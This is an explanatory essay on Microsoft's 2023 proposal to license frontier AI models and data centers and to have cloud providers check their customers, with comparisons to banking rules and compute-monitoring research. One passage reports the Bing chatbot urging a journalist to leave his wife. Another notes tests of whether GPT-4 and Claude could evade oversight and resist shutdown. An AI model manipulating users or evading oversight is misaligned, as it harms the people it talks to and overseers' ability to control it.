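# Microsoft's 2023 proposal to license AI data centers and check their customers

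## What Microsoft proposed in May 2023, and why then

On 25 May 2023, Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (the Blueprint), a policy paper by Brad Smith, its vice chair and president. Smith presented it the same day in a speech in Washington. He asked governments to require separate licenses for the few most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and for the data centers that train and run them. He also wanted AI and cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks must. Any AI that controls a power grid or a water system would need a "safety brake", a built-in means of shutting it down.

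Microsoft's request for data-center licenses is odd because the company would need them itself. It is a hyperscaler, a company that, like Amazon and Google, runs cloud data centers at very large scale and rents out their computing power. A regulator can refuse, delay or revoke a license, so Smith was inviting the government to hold a veto over one of Microsoft's own main businesses, much as he wrote that it does with telecommunications networks.

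Other companies did not go so far. Kahn (2023), in the Fortune article *Microsoft*, noted that Google, in a policy paper published days earlier, had asked existing regulators to update their rules but had not called for a new agency. IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, not for the underlying technology. Even Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whose call for licensing Smith endorsed, had asked the Senate to require licenses for models but did not include data centers in his proposal.

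### The spring of 2023

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 is a foundation model, meaning a large model that learns from a vast, general body of data and can then do many different tasks, from drafting a speech to writing code. In response to the release, an open letter called for a six-month pause to give society more time to consider the risks, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

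On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google at the White House, and President Biden dropped by. According to The White House (2023), they discussed openness about AI systems, ways of testing them, and protecting them from attackers. The account does not mention licenses. Smith wrote the Blueprint partly as a reply to that meeting, and its firmest promises were part of that reply. Microsoft would adopt a federal risk-management framework across its AI services, have experts from outside the product teams attack high-risk systems before release, and publish a yearly transparency report. Microsoft could do all of this without Congress, but the licenses required a new law.

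A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee discussed licensing at a public hearing on 16 May. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the license. He also proposed safety tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by independent experts. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". According to the law firm Pillsbury, at least four senators, including Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported a federal agency for AI.

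Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not yet imagine a licensing scheme that would fit such a vast technology. Altman answered that he wanted one for what models might do as they approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, and not for what they could do at the time. Smith wanted licensing sooner, and gave GPT-4 as his example of the class of model that needed a license.

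Microsoft made its proposal when senators were openly asking companies what to enact and Fortune (2023) saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules itself. A company with a finished plan therefore had a good chance of shaping the first draft. GeekWire, citing The Washington Post, reported that Smith had already shown his proposals to Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, who was working on his own framework. In public, Smith explained the proposal by pointing to social media, which the industry had cheered a decade earlier for its effect on democracy, only to watch others turn it into a weapon. On 29 June he took the plan to Brussels, where the European Union was finishing its AI Act, and published the European version in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (Smith, 2023).

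### Microsoft, OpenAI and the machine in Iowa

Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and its supplier of computing. After investments in 2019 and 2021, Microsoft (2023) announced a third in January 2023, which it called "multiyear" and "multibillion dollar" without disclosing the sum. The same agreement made Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the exclusive provider of computing for all of OpenAI's research and products. Smith's plan would therefore have required one license for a company in which Microsoft had invested billions and another for Microsoft's own data centers. Senators had already raised the relationship at the May hearing, and Smith expected suspicion about it. In the speech, which Microsoft released as a podcast titled *Governing AI*, he imagined listeners trying to work out where Microsoft fitted into the plan and told them that "we fit in at every layer".

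Microsoft and OpenAI have since loosened their partnership. In April 2026 they amended their agreement to let OpenAI serve its customers from any cloud, though Microsoft remains the primary one (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI has still grown. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, found that it was $10 billion between July and September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total.

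Smith's main example was a data center just west of Des Moines, Iowa. He told his Washington audience that everyone was talking about GPT-4 but nobody asked where it was made. Engineers in California had designed it, he said, but "it was really made in Iowa". Microsoft had built a single supercomputer there exclusively for OpenAI, with more than 285,000 CPU cores (general-purpose processors) and more than 10,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI arithmetic because they handle many calculations at once. Each GPU server had a network link of 400 gigabits per second.

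Smith said the machine opened in March 2020, and Microsoft announced it at its developer conference that May. Microsoft ranked it among the world's five most powerful supercomputers, but Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers* marks that rank as unconfirmed. The machine is small by later standards. Microsoft says the one at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin has hundreds of thousands of newer GPUs.

Officials have no obvious place to go to inspect software, but a supercomputer like the one in Iowa sits in a building with an owner. In 2023, very few data centers could train a model like GPT-4. Smith called such data centers "an effective control point" for regulation.

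That holds better for training than for deployment. A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, and then deploys the finished model to answer users. GPT-4 was trained in one place, but by Smith's account Microsoft ran it in advanced data centers in several countries, which did not need the same specialized equipment. He also conceded that moving a model's weights across a border was "currently trivial". A government that licensed only the training site would lose control of the model as soon as somebody copied the weights, which helps explain why Smith wanted licenses to cover deployment too.

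### The five points

The Blueprint has five parts, and licensing is only one element of them.

1. Governments should build on safety frameworks that already exist, above all the AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had finished in January 2023.
2. The law should require safety brakes in AI systems that control critical infrastructure, and should allow those systems to run only in licensed data centers.
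3. Regulation should follow the way companies build AI, with existing law for the applications people use and new licenses for the most capable models and for the data centers beneath them.
4. Companies should be more open about their AI systems, and academics and nonprofits should get access to computing power they cannot afford.
5. Governments and companies should work together to use AI against the problems that new technology brings, such as faked video.

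Only the second and third points were contentious. Smith called the third the most substantive part of the paper. The other three would have committed Microsoft to little beyond what it was already doing or was glad to do, and none of them requires a regulator's permission.

### Licenses, customer checks and inspections

Smith did not want to license AI in general. He wanted to reach what he called highly capable models, the small number at or near the frontier, and he left it to governments to draw the line with the industry's help. His suggestion was to start with computing power. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the total that a developer spends on training is a rough measure of how capable the model will be:

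total FLOP = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds of training

If 10,000 chips each complete 10¹⁴ operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), together they perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Real machines run well below their chips' top speed, so the true figure would be lower. A compute provider, meaning any firm that rents out such chips, can estimate this total without knowing anything about the model, which is the main reason the measure appeals to a regulator. Smith admitted that any fixed threshold becomes outdated as better methods achieve the same ability with less computing. He proposed no number for the threshold, and he wanted a test of actual capabilities to replace it "in short order".

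Licensing forbids an activity until the regulator agrees to it, whereas notification only requires a developer to tell the regulator beforehand. Smith did not clearly separate the two in his speech. He said the agency should be "informed of the testing" before a model's release, and a moment later that "AI will require a license". The written version explains more clearly that giving advance notice of large training runs would be one condition of holding a license, alongside risk assessments and outside testing.

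The customer checks come from banking's "know your customer" (KYC) rules, which require a bank to verify who a customer is, judge how risky that customer is, and watch the account for signs of money laundering or terrorist finance. Smith extended the idea to "KY3C", short for know your cloud, your customer and your content. Under the customer part, a cloud company would have to find out who is behind a rented cluster of GPUs, at least where the use is sensitive.

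A license is of little use unless someone can check that its holder follows the terms, and it matters a great deal who does the checking. American officials inspecting the Iowa site would act under American law, which binds Microsoft whether or not it agrees to the inspection. International inspectors work for an international body, under an agreement between states, and check that what a state or a company has declared is true. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Altman cited it to the senators as a precedent. Microsoft could not arrange an international inspection by itself, because the US government would first have to agree to let the inspectors in.

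The Blueprint says little about how countries would work together. Smith wrote that national licensing should give "a footing for international cooperation" between countries with shared safety and security goals, because rules in one country would not be enough. He did not mention international inspectors. Such cooperation could range from sharing test results, which a company might welcome, to letting foreign officials inspect a data center in Iowa, which it might oppose.

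### Who agreed and who did not

Microsoft argued that frontier AI had become too consequential to leave to the "good judgment and self-restraint" of its developers, and that a licensing requirement for models would be hard to enforce without also licensing AI data centers.

Critics who reject licensing thought Microsoft was trying to protect its own market. Kahn reported the fear of "regulatory capture", in which big firms bend the rules to keep competitors out. He also noted that developers of open-source models could hardly know their customers, because anyone can download their work. CyberScoop's *Microsoft urges lawmakers to adopt new guidelines for responsible AI* reported concerns that licenses would hurt start-ups, and GeekWire observed that few rivals could match the nearly 350 people Microsoft already had working on AI governance. Smith replied that any company could build its own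 data center and qualify for a license. That is partly fair, but most start-ups were unable to build a machine like the one in Iowa even before anyone proposed licensing it. Firms just below the frontier had the most to fear, because they had enough computing power to cross a threshold but little or no compliance staff.

Other people agree that the cloud is a sensible place to monitor AI but dislike Microsoft's terms. Some would settle for reports to a regulator instead of permits. Some distrust making the hyperscalers gatekeepers over customers who also compete with them. The scientist Gary Marcus, who sat beside Altman at the May hearing, made a similar complaint, though not about data centers. He thought the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "trust us". He wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs, and he wanted independent scientists to examine AI systems before their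 public release.

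## Microsoft's case for licensing models and data centers

Smith's case for licensing starts with an admission that developers of the most advanced AI models, Microsoft included, cannot fully predict what those models will do. He wrote that as developers made their models larger, they saw some new abilities they had expected, but also others that nobody had predicted and smaller models had not shown. Even after careful testing, Microsoft had sometimes discovered a model's limits only by releasing it to a restricted group of users.

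Bing Chat, the AI version of Microsoft's search engine, was a recent example. In late summer 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI began testing the underlying model, GPT-4, by trying to make it give harmful answers. Microsoft then did many more rounds of this testing on the search product before launching it in February 2023. On Valentine's Day, a *New York Times* journalist talked to the chatbot for two hours, and it urged him to leave his wife. Senator Josh Hawley raised this at a hearing that September. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), the official record of the hearing, Smith answered that only 20,000 people had access at the time, that Microsoft had not envisioned such a use, and that it had fixed the problem by the next day.

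Microsoft fixed the problem quickly, but it alone had decided how to test the product, who could use it and when the problem was solved. Smith thought the public had so far benefited from the high standards that American developers set for themselves. But he did not want to rely on self-restraint alone, because not everyone who builds such models means well or is well equipped. Some people would use AI as a weapon, he wrote, and others would underestimate its dangers. When Hawley accused him of asking parents to trust Microsoft with their children, Smith said he was not asking for trust, which was why he wanted a licensing obligation. Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed.

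The Bing episode also complicates Smith's argument. Experts had tested the chatbot for months without preventing what a journalist got it to do in one evening, so a government examination before release might well have missed the problem too. The episode supports continuing supervision more strongly than a single test before release, and Smith asked for both.

### From the model to the building

A license for models does little good if developers can avoid it by not applying and the regulator cannot find out who is training one. Smith therefore wanted to go "one layer deeper" and license the data centers too. Training a frontier model takes huge amounts of computing power, specialized chips and difficult engineering, so a developer needs a data center and cannot use ordinary office machines. If the government licenses data centers and forbids developers to use any others, an unlicensed developer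 has nowhere to train a frontier model. In this argument the data center license is mainly a way of enforcing the model license, although Smith also wanted it for the security of the sites.

William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, testified beside Smith in September and disputed the premise, telling the Senate Judiciary Committee that "no nation, and certainly no company, controls a chokepoint to AI development". He said that developers had published their algorithms, that anyone could send software across the world at the press of a button, and that foreign companies were competing with American computing platforms. Nvidia sells the chips that fill these data centers, so it had a commercial reason to play down any chokepoint.

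Dally and Smith were partly addressing different cases. Smith's argument assumes only that a developer in the United States cannot train a frontier model without a large data center that American law can reach, which was a safe assumption in 2023. Dally's objection concerns developers in other countries who use data centers there, and an American license would not affect them. Data centers are a real control point, but only at the national level, as Smith partly conceded when he wrote that domestic rules would not be enough.

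### Three layers and a new agency

Smith wanted the law to follow the way engineers build AI. He drew the technology as a stack of five rows, from top to bottom: applications such as ChatGPT, the interfaces through which applications reach a model, the model itself, the software that speeds up training, and the data center. For legal purposes, he reduced these to three layers, each with its own rules.

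Smith thought existing law was mostly sufficient for AI applications. A bank may not discriminate by race or sex in mortgage decisions, whether or not it uses an AI system. Smith wrote that nobody was proposing to let people defend themselves in court by saying "a machine made me do it". The same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, so the regulator that knows the product is best placed to judge it. For instance, the Food and Drug Administration would need people who understand AI in clinical trials, and the Federal Aviation Administration would need people who understand it in aircraft design.

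Smith thought the other two layers needed new law in the form of the two licenses, which a new government agency would administer. In September he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this agency should be independent but should not take over other agencies' work. For example, he did not want every new drug approval to move there from the FDA. He called licensing "indispensable" in certain high-risk situations but insufficient for everything else.

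At the hearing, Smith also went further than he had in May, saying that certain applications with the highest risk should need their own license. The Blueprint has no license for applications, though it would require AI controlling critical infrastructure to run in a licensed data center. Licensing applications would have given the agency much more to do, since it would have to judge uses as well as models. Smith was there to support a framework for an AI law that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Hawley had just published, which would license companies engaged in high-risk AI development.

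Smith set three goals for the model license. It should ensure that developers meet safety and security objectives when they build and deploy a model. It should keep information flowing between license holders and the regulator, so that the regulator learns of important developments in time to act. And it should give countries with similar aims a basis for cooperation. In his written testimony for the September hearing, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith (2023) explained the last goal with an example from aviation. Common standards let an airplane fly from Brussels to New York without a refit, and he wanted an AI system judged safe in one country to be accepted as safe in another. That would spare companies repeated examinations, but it depends on countries trusting each other's examiners.

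### The license for models

The agency would have to decide which models need a license. An example shows why Smith wanted a threshold based on computing to give way soon to one based on abilities. Suppose the government draws the line at 10²⁵ FLOP, and suppose that better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. (Both numbers are only for illustration.) After *t* years, the computing needed to match a model that once sat exactly on the line is:

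C(t) = 10²⁵ × 2⁻ᵗ

After three years, training a model with the same dangerous abilities takes 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth of the original amount, so a developer could build one without needing a license.

Testing a model's abilities solves that problem, but testers can examine a model only once it exists. Smith wanted to look for high ability in areas that matter for safety and security, and for breakthroughs that people need to understand before going further. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had already run such a test on GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude, examining whether they could evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. It concluded that neither could. A developer can calculate the computing power for a planned training run in advance, but the model's abilities may surprise everyone, as Smith stressed. The agency can therefore use an ability threshold to decide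 whether to allow a release, but a developer cannot reliably use one to decide whether to ask permission before training. For that decision, some measure like computing power would probably still be needed.

Smith also did not make clear whether he wanted to license models because they are more advanced than others or because they are dangerous. He wrote of a small number of very advanced models, some of them "redefining the frontier". If the threshold for a license rises with the frontier, last year's model will no longer need one, although it is as dangerous as before. A threshold set at a fixed level of danger would cover more developers every year as computing gets cheaper, so the number of licensed models would not stay small. Smith offered Microsoft's specialized knowledge to help governments choose, which is sensible because few people outside the leading companies had it in 2023,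 but it also means that future license holders would help decide who needs a license.

Once a model is over the line, its developer would have to meet a series of conditions. Smith gave them as examples of what he envisioned:

- The developer tells the regulator in advance about a large training run.
- It carries out a comprehensive risk assessment that looks for dangerous or breakthrough abilities.
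- Its own experts and outside experts test the model extensively before release.
- The project passes "multiple checkpoints along the way", apparently meaning points at which somebody reviews it before it continues.
- The extent of deployment depends on the risk that remains, and on how well users, regulators and others can manage it.
- Monitoring continues after release, to confirm that the safeguards work and that people still control the model.

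Under the condition on deployment, a model could be acceptable for a few hundred researchers but not for the public, or acceptable next year once hospitals or power companies have prepared for it. In his chart of the scheme, Smith likewise refers to a license for "permitted uses". A regulator with this power would decide who may use each release of a model and for what, not just whether the model passes.

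The chart also requires deployment in a licensed data center. Read literally, the plan would forbid the open release of any model above the threshold, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it anywhere, and nobody could guarantee that it runs only at licensed sites. Smith did not spell out this consequence in May, but in his September testimony he listed the effect on open-source models among the consequences that Congress still had to consider.

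The text and the chart also differ on when the model license applies. In the text, a developer needs a license "to develop or deploy" a highly capable model, which suggests that it needs permission before training starts. In the chart, developers first meet safety and security requirements and then get a license for deployment. Smith's comparison at the hearing fits the chart better, because it implies that a company needs a license to release a model but not to build one. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that nobody can drive a car without a license, and that nobody should be able to make a model available before passing "through that gate".

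If training is itself dangerous, a license for deployment comes too late, because a thief can steal an unreleased model and the developer's staff may start using it before any outsider has seen it. Advance notice helps only if the regulator can act on it, and Smith did not say whether a developer must wait for an answer.

Smith's written testimony in September was also more tentative than the Blueprint. In the Blueprint, published in May, he wrote that deployments "will need to be controlled" and that monitoring would be "essential". In the testimony, a licensing regime "may" require advance notice and risk assessments, and monitoring "may also help". Witnesses tend to be polite about details when a committee is still drafting legislation, so the softer wording is weak evidence of a retreat. On the same day, Smith said aloud without hedging that the most advanced models should need a government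 license before they go forward.

### The license for data centers

To get its license, a data center operator would have to show technical abilities in cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture". Smith added that it would "potentially" have to show compliance with export controls, which are national laws that require permission to send listed technology, such as advanced chips, to certain countries or users. In his chart, he included export controls without the "potentially". He did not define safety architecture, but elsewhere he wanted the operator to be able to stop an AI system if the application's safeguards failed.

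The security conditions make sense even without the control-point argument. The weights of a frontier model may have been very expensive to produce, and they fit on storage devices that a person can carry. If someone steals a copy, the conditions in the developer's license become useless because the thief has not agreed to them. A developer who rents computing power depends on the operator's locks, staff and network, so it is reasonable to hold the operator responsible for them.

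After that, the operator would have continuing duties. Smith thought several were worth considering:

- The operator protects models from attack and exchanges information about threats with the developer and a regulator.
- It checks who is using a model, at least in sensitive cases.
- It helps the government to enforce export controls as these develop.
- It keeps the ability to intervene in AI systems that run critical infrastructure.

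He also suggested, though only as "one possible approach", that somebody should report any use of computing large enough to look like a big training run, so that a regulator could investigate. This suggestion matters most for enforcing the scheme, because without such reports the agency would have no regular way to notice developers who do not apply for a license.

The developer would have a matching duty to use only licensed data centers, which Smith called knowing one's cloud. He expected several licensed suppliers to compete, and he would let a developer build its own data center and get it licensed. In September, Smith made two of the continuing duties, checking customers and being able to stop AI in critical infrastructure, conditions for getting a license. This is stricter because an operator would have to prepare for them before opening, rather than promise to take them on later.

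### "Testing" or "training"

The Blueprint describes the data center license in two ways. In the text, Smith promised to support licenses for operators of data centers "used for the testing or deployment of these models". In the chart, the license covers "training and deployment". Testing examines a model that training has produced, so the two versions cover different data centers.

Read literally, the text does not require a license for a data center used only to train models. Yet Smith built his argument on that kind of site, and the control-point argument is strongest there. The supercomputer in Iowa existed so that OpenAI could develop its models. If engineers trained a model there, tested it on other machines and served customers from data centers in other countries, the Iowa site would need no license.

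Smith's promise refers to "testing or deployment," while the chart says "training and deployment." The omission of training is probably a slip, and the chart is the better guide to what he meant. In the sentence just before the promise, he wrote of the data centers where developers build and deploy highly capable models, and he used similar words in the foreword. The next paragraph also gives the Iowa site as an example of a control point. A bill that copied the promise's wording would have exempted the most important data centers, those used only for training. Microsoft still left both wordings unchanged when it adapted the paper for Smith's Japanese and Indian editions later in 2023.

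### One model from plan to release

The scheme is easier to judge with an example. Imagine a developer, Alder, that wants to train a model on 20,000 chips rented from a cloud company, Birch. Each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, and the run will last 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The government has set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, so Alder's model will need a license. The following account assumes the scheme works as Smith seems to have intended, using the chart rather than the text where they differ on training sites.

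1. Birch applies to the new agency for a data center license. The agency must grant it before Birch may host a model of this size.
2. Alder calculates that its run will cross the threshold and tells the agency in advance. Under the text of the Blueprint it also needs the agency's permission to develop the model. Under the chart, notice is enough for the moment.
3. Alder confirms that Birch has a license. If Birch has none, Alder must find another supplier or build and license a site of its own.
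4. Training starts. Birch guards the site and exchanges information about threats with Alder and the agency. If the government has adopted the reporting option, the agency also hears about the run from the data center side.
5. Alder assesses the risks and takes the project through its checkpoints. Smith did not say whether Alder or the agency decides that the project may continue.
6. Alder's staff and outside experts test the finished model, and the agency learns of the testing. Smith did not say who chooses the outside experts, or whether they report to the agency or to Alder.
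7. The agency decides whether Alder may deploy the model and for which uses. Alder must wait for this decision.
8. Alder releases the model on licensed sites. Monitoring continues, Birch checks customers in sensitive cases, and both companies tell the agency about anything important for safety.

The reporting in step 4 could give the agency early warning. Alder's chips together complete 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the run passes the threshold during its fifteenth day. If Alder didn't report the run, a prompt report from Birch would leave the agency about 85 days to step in before the model was finished, which is more warning than most regulators get. The agency would get that warning only if Birch could recognize a training run from the outside and had a duty to report it.

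Suppose that Alder and Birch are the same company, which Smith allowed, or that Birch owns a large share of Alder, an arrangement close to the one between Microsoft and OpenAI. Birch would then be reporting on itself or on its own investment. It might do so honestly, since it could lose a valuable license. But the scheme relies on the operator to watch the developer, and here the operator would have a strong reason to want the developer to succeed, so somebody else would have to watch Birch.

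### Who checks the license holders

Smith did not say who the inspector would be. The Blueprint uses the word "inspection" only for a proposed public register, in which people could look up where high-risk AI systems are in use. It uses "auditing" only for Microsoft's internal procedures. It often mentions "enforcement" in connection with existing laws, export controls and the licenses, and Microsoft promised to support the "effective enforcement" of licensing. Smith offered the data center license as the means of enforcement, but that license would also have to be enforced. The closest he came to describing an inspector was a regulator who might investigate after a report of heavy computing use.

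Senators Blumenthal and Hawley's framework would have an independent oversight body conduct audits. Smith spoke approvingly of this in September and added that the body might monitor best "in partnership with licensees". Blumenthal also told the Senate Judiciary Committee that federal enforcement would not be enough by itself. He wanted private individuals to be able to sue, and he and Hawley, both former state attorneys general, wanted a role for the states. License holders would then have several overseers, including some the federal agency could not restrain, while Smith's plan has only one, with unstated powers.

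In his September 2023 testimony, Brad Smith proposed that cloud companies prove, on a continuing basis, that they had taken the necessary steps to protect their sites, but he did not say how often anyone would check. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, but the proof could be a visit every month or a form every other year. Operators add chips, change software and take on new customers all the time, so a site that met the conditions in January might not meet them in June.

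Access is harder still, because each condition requires a different kind of access. An official can judge fences and door locks by walking around the building. To check whether Birch has reported every large training run, the official needs records of what all of Birch's customers are doing, including customers who compete with one another. To check Alder's risk assessment, somebody has to examine the model, perhaps with its usual safeguards switched off. A company could sincerely welcome the building inspection and fight the other two kinds of access in court. Smith promised to support enforcement, but his promise does not make clear which kinds of access Microsoft had in mind.

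Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University who testified at the same hearing, told the senators that audits, assessments and certifications are necessary, but that companies turn them into box-checking exercises. Many of Smith's conditions would produce similar documents, such as notices, risk assessments and test reports. These are much less useful if officials cannot compare them with what is happening inside the data center.

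An agency can enforce its rules by threatening to revoke a license, but the Blueprint does not say when a license would be suspended or revoked, and it includes no fines or right of appeal. It is also unclear whether the license would cover a single data center or the company operating it, because Smith wrote of licensed data centers in some sentences and licensed operators in others. The difference matters for Microsoft because it has many data centers. If each site has its own license, the agency can close a badly run data center and leave the rest of the cloud alone. If the company has a single license, the agency could punish a serious failure at one site only by shutting down every frontier model that Microsoft hosts, which would also harm the customers who depend on them. Microsoft would know that an agency would hesitate to do that.

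Smith said that every part of his policy paper needed more work, and it would be unfair to expect a schedule of fines from such a paper. Microsoft could have done some of that work in the later editions, but it mostly changed the emphasis. It did not name an inspector in the editions for Japan, India or Britain. In May, Microsoft had written that effective enforcement would require going down to the data centers, and in the editions for Japan and India it wrote that enforcement would "ultimately" require this. In the text of the British edition, Smith calls for "new regulations" for models and "obligations" for operators, but the chart keeps both licenses. In a later chapter, Microsoft still wants countries to include licensing for highly capable models in a voluntary code of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies.

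## Microsoft's case for customer checks by cloud companies

A regulator that has licensed a data center knows who runs it but not who is using its chips. Smith wanted cloud companies to identify those users through customer checks modeled on the ones banks use.

### How a bank knows its customers

The Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress later extended with the USA PATRIOT Act, requires American banks to check their customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) models a scheme for compute providers on these duties.

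When a company wants to open an account, the bank first confirms that the company exists and looks for its beneficial owners, the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it. The bank looks more closely at customers who seem risky and, once the account is open, reports suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the US Treasury that is both a regulator and an investigator.

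| Duty | In a bank | In a cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Verify the company and its beneficial owners | Verify whoever orders the chips, and who owns that company |
| Risk profile | Judge the risk of money laundering or terrorist finance | Check sanctions and export-control lists; ask what the chips are for and where the money comes from |
| Monitoring | Watch the size and pattern of payments | Watch how much computing the customer uses, and whether that fits the stated purpose |
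| Reports | Tell FinCEN about suspicious activity | Tell a regulator about high-risk customers or very large training runs |

Banks' identity checks would work almost unchanged for cloud companies, because a customer that can afford thousands of chips has already given the same documents to its bank. Monitoring would work much less well. A bank can see who sends and who receives a payment, and repeated transfers to a sanctioned firm are suspicious in themselves. A cloud company can see that a customer is using a lot of computing, but that isn't suspicious, since cloud companies want heavy use from all their customers and a careful developer can use as much as a reckless one.

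The banks' record is mixed. Egan and Heim note that regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, but so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers spread their money over several accounts or days, a practice called structuring that Congress has since made a crime. The system is also expensive, with American financial institutions spending an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. A cloud version would cover far fewer customers and should cost much less, but it would need real penalties from the start, and any published threshold would encourage customers to split up their computing use to stay below it.

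### Cloud, customer and content

The three duties of Smith's KY3C fall on different companies. "Know your cloud" requires developers to use only licensed data centers. It is the easiest duty to follow because a developer has only a few possible suppliers and could look up whether each is licensed.

The "know your customer" duty is harder to pin down, partly because Smith described it in two ways. His foreword gives the duty to whichever company deals directly with the customer, whether that is the model's developer, the maker of an application or the cloud operator. The detailed proposal gives it to the cloud operator. For example, a hospital might use an application from a small software firm that sends requests to GPT-4 on Microsoft's cloud. Under the foreword, the software firm would check the hospital, because the hospital is its direct customer. Under the detailed proposal, Microsoft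 might have to know the hospital as well as the software firm, because the hospital is using the model. Smith acknowledged that it was still unsettled who should collect and keep which customer data.

He also had in mind both customers who rent thousands of chips to train a model and customers who use a model that somebody else has trained. His wording about "knowing the customers who are accessing the model" fits those who use a model, but he also expected customer checks to reassure regulators that developers had the right licenses, which concerns those who train one. Few customers train models on that scale, and each spends enough to justify a long investigation. A popular model can have millions of users, and it would be impractical to check each of them that thoroughly.

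This is presumably why Smith limited the duty to "certain instances", such as sensitive uses, which he did not define in the proposal. Microsoft had reviewed sensitive uses of its own AI since 2019, about 600 of them by May 2023, but Smith did not suggest that the law should adopt the company's definition. The limit is also hard to apply, because a provider has to know what a customer is doing before it can tell whether it must find out who the customer is, and somebody planning a crime is unlikely to say that the use is sensitive. Smith left open how thorough the check should be, how long a company should keep the records, and when it would have to turn a customer away.

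"Know your content," which has little to do with banking, would require a label or other mark on video or audio produced by an AI model. It should also protect original recordings from alteration. The aim is to let the public recognize fakes, whoever made them.

### The researchers' case

Egan and Heim cited Microsoft's proposal, but their own was narrower and more fully developed. They wanted checks only on customers who use enough computing power to train a frontier model, and they did not address the use of finished models.

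Egan and Heim's best argument is that a cloud provider can measure what a customer uses and cut it off at any time, whereas a chip seller can neither recall an exported chip nor control its use. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them through the cloud. In 2023, no rule required American providers to verify who their customers were before renting them advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim did not want to ban these rentals, because a ban would give up the providers' control and push Chinese customers toward suppliers that Washington cannot reach. The argument is persuasive as long as American clouds are better or cheaper than the alternatives.

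The checks would also let officials identify the companies working on frontier AI, including newcomers that had not yet released anything.

The scheme looks practical because few customers would meet the threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the computing used for GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. A customer on this scale usually negotiates with a sales team and reserves scarce chips well in advance, so the provider has time to investigate. Most other customers would stay far below the threshold. For those whose needs grow unexpectedly, the provider would keep a running total of computing used and issue warnings at points such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

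A provider would ask for proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, and the nationality and home address of each beneficial owner. It would also ask what the customer planned to use the chips for, and look into anyone subletting them from the customer. It would then compare the answers with a government list of warning signs, such as unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing than the leading models need. That last sign would fit an honest company ahead of its rivals as well as a front for a foreign army, so a report could only be the start of an inquiry.

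Egan and Heim did not claim that the scheme would catch everything. Some smaller models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers from the checks would miss those models.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) then described four jobs a cloud provider could do for a regulator: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and denying computing to those who break the rules. It suggested, for example, that a provider could refuse to supply a large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. Smith had only suggested reporting such runs for investigation. Refusal is stronger because it stops an unlicensed developer before training begins, but it also requires a cloud company to turn away a very large order.

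### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones. They found that providers already collect most of what a basic scheme would need:

- Names, addresses, payment details and the internet addresses from which customers log in. Customers can fake much of this.
- The type and number of chips a customer has rented, and for how long. Providers need this for billing, and it is very hard for a customer to falsify.
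- The power a cluster draws and the traffic between its machines. A customer can disguise these patterns, but probably only by slowing down its own work.
- How hard each chip is working. Some providers collect this, and others could with existing tools.

By themselves, billing records give only an upper limit on the computing a customer used. To judge what kind of work it was, the provider has to look at patterns of use. Training a frontier model in 2024 typically kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with heavy traffic between them and little to the outside world, which is a different pattern from answering users' questions.

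Software can learn to recognize such patterns. In one test that Heim and colleagues cite, using records of more than 3,000 jobs, it distinguished AI workloads with 95 percent accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most reports to the regulator could be false alarms if frontier training runs are rare. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs a year, of which 10 are frontier training runs, and the software misjudges 5 percent of each kind. It would find nine or ten of the frontier runs but also flag about 50 other jobs, so roughly five of every six reports would be wrong. The researchers who ran the tests had also produced most of the jobs themselves, under tidier conditions than those in a commercial cloud, and none of the jobs was disguised. Heim and colleagues therefore suggested asking customers to declare what they are doing and using the software to check their declarations.

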